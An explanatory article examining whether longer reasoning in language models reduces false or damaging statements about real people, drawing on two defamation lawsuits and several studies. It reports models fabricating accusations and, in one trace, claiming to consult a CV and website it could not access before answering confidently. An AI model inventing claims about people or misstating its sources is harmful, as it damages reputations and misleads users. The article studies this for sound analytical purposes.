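# Does more inference-time reasoning curb false or damaging statements about real people?

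## What counts as a false or damaging statement, and how it is measured

Inference-time reasoning is intermediate text that some AI language models generate between receiving a question and answering it. ("Inference" means running a trained model, as opposed to training it.) Developers introduced it largely to improve results in mathematics and programming, and most large commercial chatbots now offer it. People use these chatbots to look each other up, and a wrong answer about a job applicant or a local politician can seriously harm that person. Users and developers can often choose how long a model reasons, so it would be useful to know whether longer reasoning makes such answers rarer. Some researchers find that reasoning helps a model recall facts, while others find that longer reasoning adds errors. Training may also matter more than reasoning time. Most of the evidence comes from general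 factual questions, and only a little comes from questions about people.

### What happens before the answer

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and picks one. An ordinary model starts answering immediately, but developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate reasoning first. This reasoning trace might list candidate facts, compare them, or consider another interpretation of the question. Companies often hide the trace from users or show only a summary.

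The trace affects the answer because the model computes the answer from text that includes the trace. A correct recollection in the trace makes a correct answer more likely, but a wrong guess that the trace repeats and builds on can make a wrong answer more likely. Unless the model has documents or a search tool, the trace cannot bring in outside information, and the model has only its stored knowledge, meaning what it can recall from training. A question that the model must answer from stored knowledge alone is a closed-book question.

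Reasoning effort is a setting that influences how long a model reasons. It can be a named level (low, medium, high) or a maximum number of tokens. A hybrid model is one whose reasoning a user or developer can switch on or off. These settings don't determine the exact length, because the same model usually writes more reasoning for a hard question than an easy one. Some chat products choose the effort automatically, so someone with a screenshot of a false answer may be unable to tell how much reasoning came before it.

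A model's response to a closed-book question about a person can be a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, which is either a refusal to answer or a response such as "I don't know." A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

### False, damaging, or both

A statement is false if it doesn't match the facts, and damaging if it would make people who believed it think worse of its subject. English defamation law combines the two. Binns and Edwards (2024) write in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that the tort arises when someone publishes false information that tends to damage a person's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person. When evaluating models, it is better to measure falsity and damage separately, because each can occur without the other.

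Binns offers his own case as an example of a false statement that did little harm. A clickbait website printed a quotation he had never given, apparently produced by a language model, and placed him at Cambridge when he works at Oxford. He and Edwards call this relatively trivial, though they add that appearing on such a site might lower his standing a little. Their example of a statement both false and damaging is ChatGPT's claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal, when he was the whistleblower.

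A statement can also be damaging and true. Binns and Edwards mention two men who share a name, one a convicted terrorist and the other a technology expert. A report of the conviction may harm the first man, but it is accurate. An AI system falsely attributed the conviction to the second man. Many statements are both true and harmless, such as that Mark Walters hosts a radio show.

Claims about people also differ in whether anyone can check them. For an invented town treasurer, "She resigned in 2019" is a factual claim, which a record can confirm or refute. "She was careless with public money" is an evaluative claim, a judgement of a person's character, competence or conduct. "She resigned because she expected an investigation" is a speculative claim, a guess about a person's motives, private life, guilt or future that the evidence does not settle. Nearly all tests of models cover only factual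 claims, because those can be scored against known answers. This is a limitation because the other two kinds can do as much damage and often contain factual claims themselves.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Walters is an American gun rights campaigner. On 3 May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist who sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, wanted a summary of a legal complaint that the foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what followed. OpenAI was the defendant, but its account cites the chat logs at each step.

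Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new session and supplied only the document's web address. One second later, ChatGPT returned a message that it could not access the internet or read documents there. Riehl entered the address again, and ChatGPT produced a summary describing a suit over embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of the foundation. On the next attempt, the output named Walters as the defendant. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT generated one.

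The allegation was false. The real complaint had nothing to do with Walters or embezzlement, Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer or finance chief, and the case number in the output belonged to an unrelated case. The job title, the case number and the made-up paragraph are examples of confident elaboration, which is specific detail that a model states without doubt and without good grounds. Riehl's request for the paragraph also contained a false premise, an untrue claim that a question takes for granted, though ChatGPT had introduced that claim a moment earlier.

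The model's knowledge largely stopped in 2021 and the complaint dated from 2023, so no amount of reasoning could have enabled the model to recall its contents. It should have declined to answer, as it did in its first reply. The next day, Riehl and Walters both entered the same words again, and neither could reproduce the error. Because models pick tokens partly by chance, a single bad output proves that an error can happen, but finding out how often requires asking the same question many times.

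The Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out three independent grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts about Walters. Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors, had met fictional answers before, and did not believe this one.
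- Walters failed to show fault, either as negligence or as "actual malice", the stricter standard for public figures, which requires knowledge that a statement is false or reckless disregard of whether it is.
- Walters could not show any damages that he was entitled to recover.

In passages quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the court refused to treat a publisher as negligent merely for knowing that it can make mistakes. The court reasoned that such a rule would amount to strict liability and would stop any company, however careful, from operating a model like ChatGPT. Walters had argued that disclaimers should not be enough to escape liability, and compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that the story may be untrue (Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025).

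OpenAI won because of who read the text, what he already knew and what Walters could prove, not because the output was accurate. Tedone notes that an English claimant might well fail for a similar reason, since the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm and the only reader disbelieved the allegation. Tedone also doubts that courts can keep assuming that readers are sceptical as people come to trust chatbots more. A test of a model doesn't need to settle these legal questions, because an invented accusation of embezzlement is a false and damaging kind of statement whether or not a court would award money for it.

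The record shows that Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no reasoning mode. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, sixteen months after the exchange. The case can illustrate the kind of error at issue, but it is not evidence for or against longer reasoning.

### Starbuck v. Google

A Delaware case has gone further, though it has not produced a finding on liability. In his *Complaint* (2025), Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI products repeatedly generated false claims that he had committed serious crimes and supported them with news articles that do not exist. According to Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, Google replied that he had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled.

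On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the suit. To decide a motion to dismiss, a Delaware court assumes that the well-pleaded allegations are true and considers only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed. The suit rests on 22 outputs dated between August and October 2025, and Google does not contend that they are true. Starbuck is not suing over statements by Bard, Google's 2023 chatbot, which are background in the opinion, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) ties the surviving claims to Bard.

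Google had relied on *Walters*. Adams answered that the Georgia court ruled after the parties had gathered evidence on what the reader saw and knew, but she had neither that evidence nor a disclaimer before her. Delaware law also does not require the reader to have believed the statement. Starbuck alleges that his lawyers wrote to Google before any of the 22 outputs appeared, while Walters did not tell OpenAI of the error before he sued.

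The outputs mix different kinds of claim. In one, Gemma, a Google model, described Starbuck as a danger to others because of a "confirmed criminal record", which he alleges is fictitious. The description is evaluative, so no answer key could mark it wrong, but it has no basis if the record is fictitious. In another exchange, the Gemini chatbot generated an explanation of why Google's executives would want to harm him, which is speculation about motive. Starbuck presents this as an admission. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), the law professor Eugene Volokh called such passages red herrings because a chatbot's statements about the facts or the law are not evidence of either. Adams was not willing to rule out Starbuck's theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. On how models work, Volokh has the stronger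 argument, because a model's fluent explanation of its own errors comes from the same process that generated them.

The record does not show whether the models were using reasoning. Starbuck attributes most of the August outputs to Gemma and most of the later ones to Gemini, without giving a version number or reasoning setting, and Adams groups the products together as "Google AI". Google offered Gemini models both with and without reasoning in 2025, so the product name does not establish whether reasoning was used.

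*AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese survey by 報新聞, checked five disputes, including these two, and found that no court had awarded damages in any of them by 15 November 2026. More claims are on the way, such as the amended and unproven complaint in *Keene v. Google*, described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Even many such cases would not yield an error rate, because lawsuits record the bad outputs but not the ordinary ones.

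### Rates and their denominators

To get a rate, researchers put a fixed set of questions to a model and mark each response as correct, wrong or an abstention. Call the numbers *C*, *W* and *A*, and the total *N*. Accuracy is *C*/*N*. The attempt rate, the share of questions that the model answers instead of abstaining, is (*C* + *W*)/*N*. The measure closest to the interests of the people whom the questions concern is the false-answer rate, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly:

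false-answer rate = attempt rate × share of attempts that are wrong

or, in symbols, *W*/*N* = (*C* + *W*)/*N* × *W*/(*C* + *W*). It can rise because the model answers more often, because its answers get worse, or both.

Published "hallucination rates" do not all use this denominator. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, *W*/(*N* − *C*). This is a sensible measure of how often a model makes something up rather than abstaining when it lacks the right answer, but it is not the chance that a user will encounter a false statement.

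An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a model is asked 100 closed-book questions about little-known people, once with short reasoning and once with long. With short reasoning it answers 40, getting 30 right and 10 wrong. With long reasoning it answers 70, getting 40 right and 30 wrong.

| Measure | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (*C*) | 30 | 40 |
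| Wrong answers (*W*) | 10 | 30 |
| Abstentions (*A*) | 60 | 30 |
| Accuracy, *C*/*N* | 30% | 40% |
| Attempt rate, (*C* + *W*)/*N* | 40% | 70% |
| Share of attempts that are wrong, *W*/(*C* + *W*) | 25% | 43% |
| False-answer rate, *W*/*N* | 10% | 30% |
| AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, *W*/(*N* − *C*) | 14% | 50% |

A developer could truthfully announce that longer reasoning had made the model more accurate, since correct answers rose from 30 to 40, but false statements about people also tripled, from 10 to 30. The formula divides the tripling almost evenly between two causes, because attempts grew by a factor of 1.75 and the share of attempts that were wrong grew by a factor of about 1.71. Greater willingness to answer would alone have raised the number of wrong answers from 10 to about 17.5.

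Long reasoning produced 10 more correct answers and 20 more wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. It might be fine for a pub quiz, but it would not be for questions about criminal records.

The AA-Omniscience figure can also rise when a model gives fewer false answers. If another model went from 30 correct, 20 wrong and 50 abstentions to 60 correct, 15 wrong and 25 abstentions, its rate would rise from 29% (20 of 70) to 38% (15 of 40), because the denominator excludes correct answers. A reported rise in a model's hallucination rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which rate was used.

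Long answers need another approach, since a biography may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. Researchers split the text into separate checkable claims and verify each one, as in the FActScore method. The error rate is the share of these claims that are false, and factual precision is the share that are true. Because the number of claims depends on how much the model writes, a longer biography can have higher precision but more false claims about its subject. For example, a biography with 4 false claims out of 20 has a precision of 80%, while one with 8 out of 50 has a precision of 84%.

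All of these measures weight errors equally, so an invented conviction counts no more than a wrong birth year. A model could therefore improve on every measure in the table and still become more dangerous to the people it describes, if its remaining errors were the serious ones.

### Three comparisons that are easy to mix up

The claim that reasoning reduces errors can rest on different kinds of experiments. The cleanest switches reasoning on and off in one hybrid model. The model's stored knowledge stays the same, so a change in false answers comes from the reasoning mode, including any habits of answering or abstaining that the developer trained into that mode. This experiment compares some reasoning with none, so it cannot show the effect of longer reasoning.

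To measure the effect of more reasoning, researchers need to vary the effort setting within one model and leave reasoning on throughout. A model might improve a lot with a short reasoning trace, then improve no further or get worse with one ten times as long. The setting influences the length of the trace but doesn't fix it, so a careful study also reports how many tokens the model actually generated.

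News reports and leaderboards most often compare a reasoning model with a different model. This helps people choose between products, but it is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the two models may also differ in size, training data, access to search, and how strongly their developers trained them to abstain. If someone put Riehl's questions to a current reasoning model and it did not accuse Walters, the model may have retrieved the complaint online, or its training data may have included press coverage of the lawsuit. Developers may also change how a model responds to a particular name. According to 報新聞, OpenAI changed how newer versions of ChatGPT described Hood, while an older version returned an error message to questions about him. A test of his name on old and new models could therefore show a large improvement even if reasoning contributed nothing.

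## The case that reasoning helps models recall facts correctly

A language model can store a fact and still answer a question about it incorrectly. Some researchers argue that reasoning helps a model recall such facts. If they are right, a model that reasons should more often give the true answer about a person instead of making one up. Their best evidence comes from comparing the same model with reasoning on and off.

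### Facts that models store but fail to produce

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often models hold facts that they fail to produce, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers commonly use as training text. To test first whether a model had stored a fact, they turned reasoning off, gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either continue the text or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task.

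Calderon and colleagues then removed the article text and asked four questions about the fact. Two followed the article's direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it answered all four correctly more than half the time. They put every question to 13 models eight times, with and without reasoning, and collected about 4.5 million responses. The table gives results for five of the models, all released in 2025, as percentages of the facts.

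| Model | Stored | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Stored but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |

GPT-5 had stored about 95% of the facts but knew only about 62% without reasoning. Reasoning recovered nearly two thirds of the difference. Across the models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but did not know without reasoning, and at most about a fifth of those it had not stored. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of reasoning, because Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known if the model knew it with or without reasoning, and models lost some facts when reasoning was on.

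Reasoning helped most with obscure subjects. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, however, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts in the popular group and only 63.3% in the obscure one. Reasoning raised the first figure by 11.3 percentage points and the second by 20.1. This is encouraging for minor public figures, although someone with a rarely read Wikipedia article is still far better documented than most people users look up. The main results pool facts on nine topics, one of which is people.

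### Switching reasoning on

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasoning brings up answers that a model would otherwise almost never give. They tested three hybrid models (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B) on two sets of 1,000 closed-book questions. One set, SimpleQA-Verified, is a corrected selection from SimpleQA, a hard factual test. The other came from EntityQuestions, which fills names into question templates. They drew 250 questions from each of four templates, which ask what company makes a product, what label represents a musician, who wrote a work and whom someone is married to.

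Some of these questions are about people. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues report that 24.1% of the original SimpleQA questions have a person's name as the answer, though such questions aren't necessarily about that person's life. The marriage template is closer to what users ask about each other, but Gekhman and colleagues do not report its results separately.

They generated 100 answers per question in each mode and scored them with a measure called pass@*k*, which is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* of the 100 answers to a question are correct, the estimate is

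pass@*k* = 1 − C(100 − *c*, *k*) / C(100, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that a random draw of *k* answers contains no correct one. Suppose that 5 of the 100 answers are correct. Then pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 5%, pass@10 is about 42%, and pass@100 is 100%.

Pass@*k* helps distinguish whether reasoning only makes fairly likely answers likelier or also produces correct answers the model would rarely give otherwise. If it only made likely answers likelier, a model without reasoning would catch up after enough attempts, and the gap would close as *k* grew. Instead, all three models did better with reasoning on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened with *k*. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@*k* at some values of *k*. The strongest model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, gained least,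 presumably because it recalled more without reasoning.

Reasoning can break complicated questions into steps, as it does in mathematics, but it also helped on questions that need only a single fact. These make up about 90% of SimpleQA-Verified, and reasoning helped no more on the complex remainder, though that group was too small for a precise comparison. Reasoning also helped on EntityQuestions, which has no complex questions.

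A model that fails to produce a fact in 100 attempts might still produce it in the next 100. But *Inside-Out* (2025), an earlier paper by Gekhman and a partly different team, describes an extreme case in which a model has an answer internally but is very unlikely to generate it even once, however often someone asks. It is therefore at least plausible that reasoning reaches facts that repeated attempts would not.

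### Extra computation and related facts

Reasoning helps models answer questions such as who wrote a book, which is odd because there is nothing to work out. Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations for this on Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The first is extra computation. A model runs its whole network once for every token it generates, so writing 500 tokens before answering takes far more processing than answering at once, whatever those tokens mean. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Accuracy rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

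The model might work better in reasoning mode simply because its developers trained it more in that mode. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues also ran a version with the filler sentence written only once. The model did worse with this version than with the long filler, so length itself mattered.

The paper's example is a question about when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. Without reasoning, the model incorrectly answered 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although its trace only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. The model also answered 2018 with the long filler, but it answered incorrectly with a single "Let me think."

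On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved performance up to about 2,048 tokens, but performance then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Gekhman and colleagues measured performance by averaging the percentage gain in pass@*k* over every *k* from 1 to 100, weighting each gain by *k*. About half the weight falls on values of *k* above 70, and *k* = 1 gets one part in 5,050. The decline is therefore mainly about whether a right answer appears somewhere in a large batch, and it doesn't establish the best length for a single answer. It also may not apply to long traces with content, because the filler was meaningless.

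The second explanation is that related facts make the right one easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, after the psychological finding that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to remember. They had a model extract the facts from each reasoning trace, then removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. With reasoning switched off, Gemini-2.5-Flash did considerably better when given the remaining facts than when given filler of the same length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the full trace with the short list of facts worked equally well.

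For example, without reasoning, the model wrongly named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the entry that named Birendra as the tenth king and gave the rest of the list to the model with reasoning off. It answered correctly. When given filler text of the same length instead, it named an earlier king.

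Filler never matched real reasoning across the whole range of *k*, so Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to priming. For a single answer, however, meaningless filler produced most of the improvement. With ordinary reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy was 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, measured on almost the same questions as the filler. A sensible-looking trace above a correct answer is weak evidence that the model reached the answer in the way the trace describes.

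### False facts in the trace

Priming can also go wrong, because the model generates the related facts itself and some are false. To see how much these errors matter, Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search to check the facts in all 100 traces for each question. They called a trace clean if every fact in it was correct, and discarded traces with no facts or with facts they could not verify.

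On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean reasoning traces (those with no false facts) led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. But hard questions could produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, even if neither caused the other. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and flawed traces for the same question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted each question's success rate from flawed traces against its rate from clean ones and fitted a line. A slope of 1 through the origin would mean that false facts made no difference, but the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. If the lines pass close to the origin, a model that answers a question correctly half the time from clean traces would answer it correctly about 42% or 43% of the time from flawed ones.

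This gap is much smaller than the one in the raw figures, so question difficulty explains much of the raw difference. Even the smaller gap is somewhat uncertain. A success rate based on ten traces is noisy, and noise in the horizontal variable flattens a fitted line, so the slope could fall below 1 without any real effect. The checker was also told to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, which could penalise true but obscure facts. And nobody inserted false facts into clean traces to test whether they cause wrong answers. Poor recall from the start of a run might produce both the false fact and the wrong answer. Still, the priming experiment showed that facts in the context influence the answer, and false ones probably do too.

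Gekhman and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a system kept only the good traces:

| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The strictest rule yields a gain of about three percentage points on each set, but it would be hard to use directly because the checker needs web search, and a system with web search could look up the answer itself. Gekhman and colleagues suggest instead that developers reward correct intermediate facts during training.

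### Training models to recall better

Developers have mostly trained models to reason about mathematics and code, so models may not reason about facts as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found a sign of this when they added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. Scores on two sets of general factual questions rose by 0.8 points on average, but three of the four models scored lower on mathematics. Forcing the models to skip reasoning lowered their scores by 6.9 points on average.

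Ma and Hewitt then trained one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They used questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, and scored only the final answer. On TriviaQA questions they had kept out of training, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Some of the improvement carried over to Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, where accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. On SimpleQA, accuracy went from 3.5% to 4.1%, a change too small to rule out chance.

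The trained model's reasoning was not obviously deeper. Its average trace on TriviaQA grew from 94 tokens to 107, and the right answer often came up sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore before settling on "Abdul Hamid", whom its trace described as a Pakistani writer. After training, it wrote "Rudyard Kipling" straight away. It's hard to credit longer reasoning for correcting this false attribution. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports relative gains of about 27% from similar training on models that did not reason at all. Ma and Hewitt's result is therefore better evidence that models store facts they don't produce than that reasoning is the way to retrieve them.

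Their scoring rule also failed to penalize false answers. An exact match earned 1 point, a longer answer containing the right one earned 0.5, and everything else earned 0. The only deduction was a small one for bad formatting, so a false answer scored the same as "I don't know". A guess could therefore raise the score but not lower it, however unlikely it was to be right.

Rewarding only the final answer can also reinforce false facts in the reasoning trace. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models this way and tracked false statements from traces that had ended in a correct answer. Later in training, the models picked those statements 4.83 percentage points more often in multiple-choice tests, versus 0.17 points more often for false statements from questions outside the training set. The increase was almost the same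 when the trace had later retracted the statement. The models also became less likely to abstain on these false facts.

The increase is small, and choosing a false option in a test differs from stating it unprompted in conversation. The experiments also concerned trivia and reading passages, not people's reputations. But the mechanism would apply to people too. If a model wrongly links someone to a crime in its trace, withdraws the claim and then answers correctly, training could still make it slightly more likely to repeat the claim.

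### From better recall to fewer false answers

The evidence that reasoning improves recall is strong, but the person being described is affected by the answer a user sees. In the earlier example with 5 correct answers out of 100, pass@100 counts the question as a success, even though someone who asks once has a 95% chance of not getting the right answer. A system also may not be able to pick out the correct answer from the batch. When Yang and colleagues generated 32 answers per question without reasoning and kept the most common one, the result was barely better than asking once.

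Some benefit remains after this objection, though a smaller one. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning also raised pass@1, by about 7 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash on SimpleQA-Verified. Calderon and colleagues compared how often models were right at least once in eight attempts with how often they were right almost every time. Reasoning improved both measures for most of the models that developers had trained to reason. For the larger Gemma3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, it produced more occasional successes but fewer reliable ones. So the benefit to a single answer seems to depend on training a model to reason, and a user probably can't get it from any chatbot simply by asking it to think harder.

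A rise in accuracy can also hide new errors. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-8B's answers to each TriviaQA question with and without reasoning. Reasoning corrected 11.74% of all answers and turned another 7.50% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about 4 points. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently even in the same mode. But if the questions were about people, the gains and losses would fall on different individuals, and a higher average would not help those about whom the model now said something false.

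The argument also has to account for abstention, because higher accuracy means fewer false answers only if the attempt rate rises by less than accuracy does. For Gemini-2.5-Flash on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning would have increased the number of false answers if it had led the model to attempt more than about 7 extra questions in every hundred. Gekhman and colleagues do not report attempt rates, so their accuracy figures can't show whether it did. Calderon and colleagues left abstentions and partly correct answers out of their grades, but put them at under 5% of responses. When a model answers nearly every question with or without reasoning, an extra correct answer almost always replaces a wrong one, so better recall probably did mean fewer false statements there. It might not for a chatbot that often declines to answer questions about private individuals, because reasoning might make it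 decline less often.

These tests also ask only questions that have an answer to recall, such as a spouse's name or a date, while false accusations often concern something that never happened. Brian Hood was involved in the bribery affair as the whistleblower, so a model trained on press reports might have stored his true role and recalled it by reasoning. Mark Walters, however, had no role in the lawsuit that ChatGPT was supposed to summarise, and the complaint was newer than the model's training data, so the model had no stored facts about the case to recall.

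## The case that longer reasoning adds false statements

Besides helping recall, longer reasoning may lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise decline. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested for this by varying how long models reasoned and counting abstentions separately from wrong answers. For most models, longer reasoning barely improved accuracy, and for several it produced many more false answers.

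### Fourteen models and three ways to lengthen reasoning

The revised version of the paper covers 14 reasoning models, all released in 2025. Six of them (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Grok-3 mini) have named effort levels. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a token budget, which Zhao and colleagues set between 256 and 2,048 tokens for Gemini and between 1,024 and 4,096 for Claude. For five smaller open models (three DeepSeek-R1-Distill and two Qwen3), they used budget forcing. Whenever a model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to its trace to make it continue, up to 12 times.

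Without a search tool, the models answered 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, and all 824 from FRAMES. The FACTS Parametric questions reflect what people commonly look up, while those in FRAMES combine several facts (for example, "Which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died?"). Some of the questions concern real people, but Zhao and colleagues don't report results for those separately, so their figures apply to factual questions in general.

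Zhao and colleagues instructed the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because, with it, both declined more than 80% of the questions. GPT-4o mini marked the answers, and its marks differed from those of human markers in only 2 of 300 sampled cases. The paper's "hallucination ratio" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions, which is the same as the false-answer rate.

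Few people who look someone up in a chatbot add an instruction like that. When Zhao and colleagues removed it for other models, Qwen3-8B gave false answers to more than 90% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 30% when it had the instruction and reasoned for its usual length. o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded 70%. Removing that one sentence from the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's false-answer rate by about 60 percentage points, a larger change than varying reasoning length produced in any model. Longer reasoning did not consistently lower the rate without the instruction either.

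### More attempts, few more correct answers

o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at high effort as at low, yet its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points while its traces nearly tripled in length. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high. The two Gemini models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smallest budget had often cut their reasoning off partway.

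False answers changed much more. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's false-answer rate rose by over 15 percentage points as its average trace grew from 300 tokens to 3,300. The rate rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, and traces grew more than eightfold for all three. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose by over 5 points on each test.

Two models gave false answers less often. Grok-3 mini's false-answer rate fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's rate fell by more than 12 points on SimpleQA and about 8 on the other two tests, though it still gave more false answers than other open models in the experiment.

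Zhao and colleagues examined the questions that a model answered falsely at one reasoning length but not at the other. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned longer on SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new false answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. On the other two tests, the figure was over 85%. Abstentions accounted for 93.1% of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided on SimpleQA by reasoning longer, and 88.8% of those that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B avoided. Longer reasoning made some models more likely to answer and others less likely, but it seldom replaced a false answer with a true one.

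Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES is an exception. When its reasoning budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the errors it avoided became correct answers. One question was who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten, had she been born three years earlier. With the smaller budget, the model stopped reasoning after working out her new birth year and answered Harold Macmillan. With the larger one, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. The model had the facts but needed more tokens to combine them, which is rarely the difficulty when someone asks for a date or a sum of money.

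In Wang and colleagues' experiment, when reasoning turned right answers into wrong ones, the models sometimes confused one entity with another or relied on unsupported associations in their reasoning traces. Such confusion is a danger for people who share a name. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, models changed right answers to wrong ones much less often than they switched from abstaining to answering. That may be partly because the prompt encouraged models to abstain, which left many declined questions that they could go on to answer with longer reasoning.

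Zhao and colleagues also report an F-score, which averages accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are correct. GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed around 52% while its reasoning grew tenfold, so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed the 9-point rise in false answers.

### How a guess hardens in the trace

One SimpleQA question is about the year John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. The correct year is 1993. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain, and did not answer.

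At high effort, the model generated 2008 and 2004 as candidate years before writing that AAAI had honoured him "maybe in 2005". It then produced a sentence announcing the 2005 award, worded as if recalled from something it had read, and added that this might be correct. Next it wrote that his CV might list the honour under 2005, and then that the fellows list on AAAI's website "indeed" included him for that year. The model had no internet access and could not have consulted the CV or the list. It restated the instruction to answer only when sure, wrote several times that it was not certain, then wrote that it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005.

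An earlier error made the model very unlikely to reach the right answer. Near the start of the trace, it wrote that AAAI had first named fellows in 2001, which must be false if Mylopoulos became one in 1993. Every candidate year that followed was later than 2001. Rereading the trace could not correct this, because the trace included the mistaken starting date.

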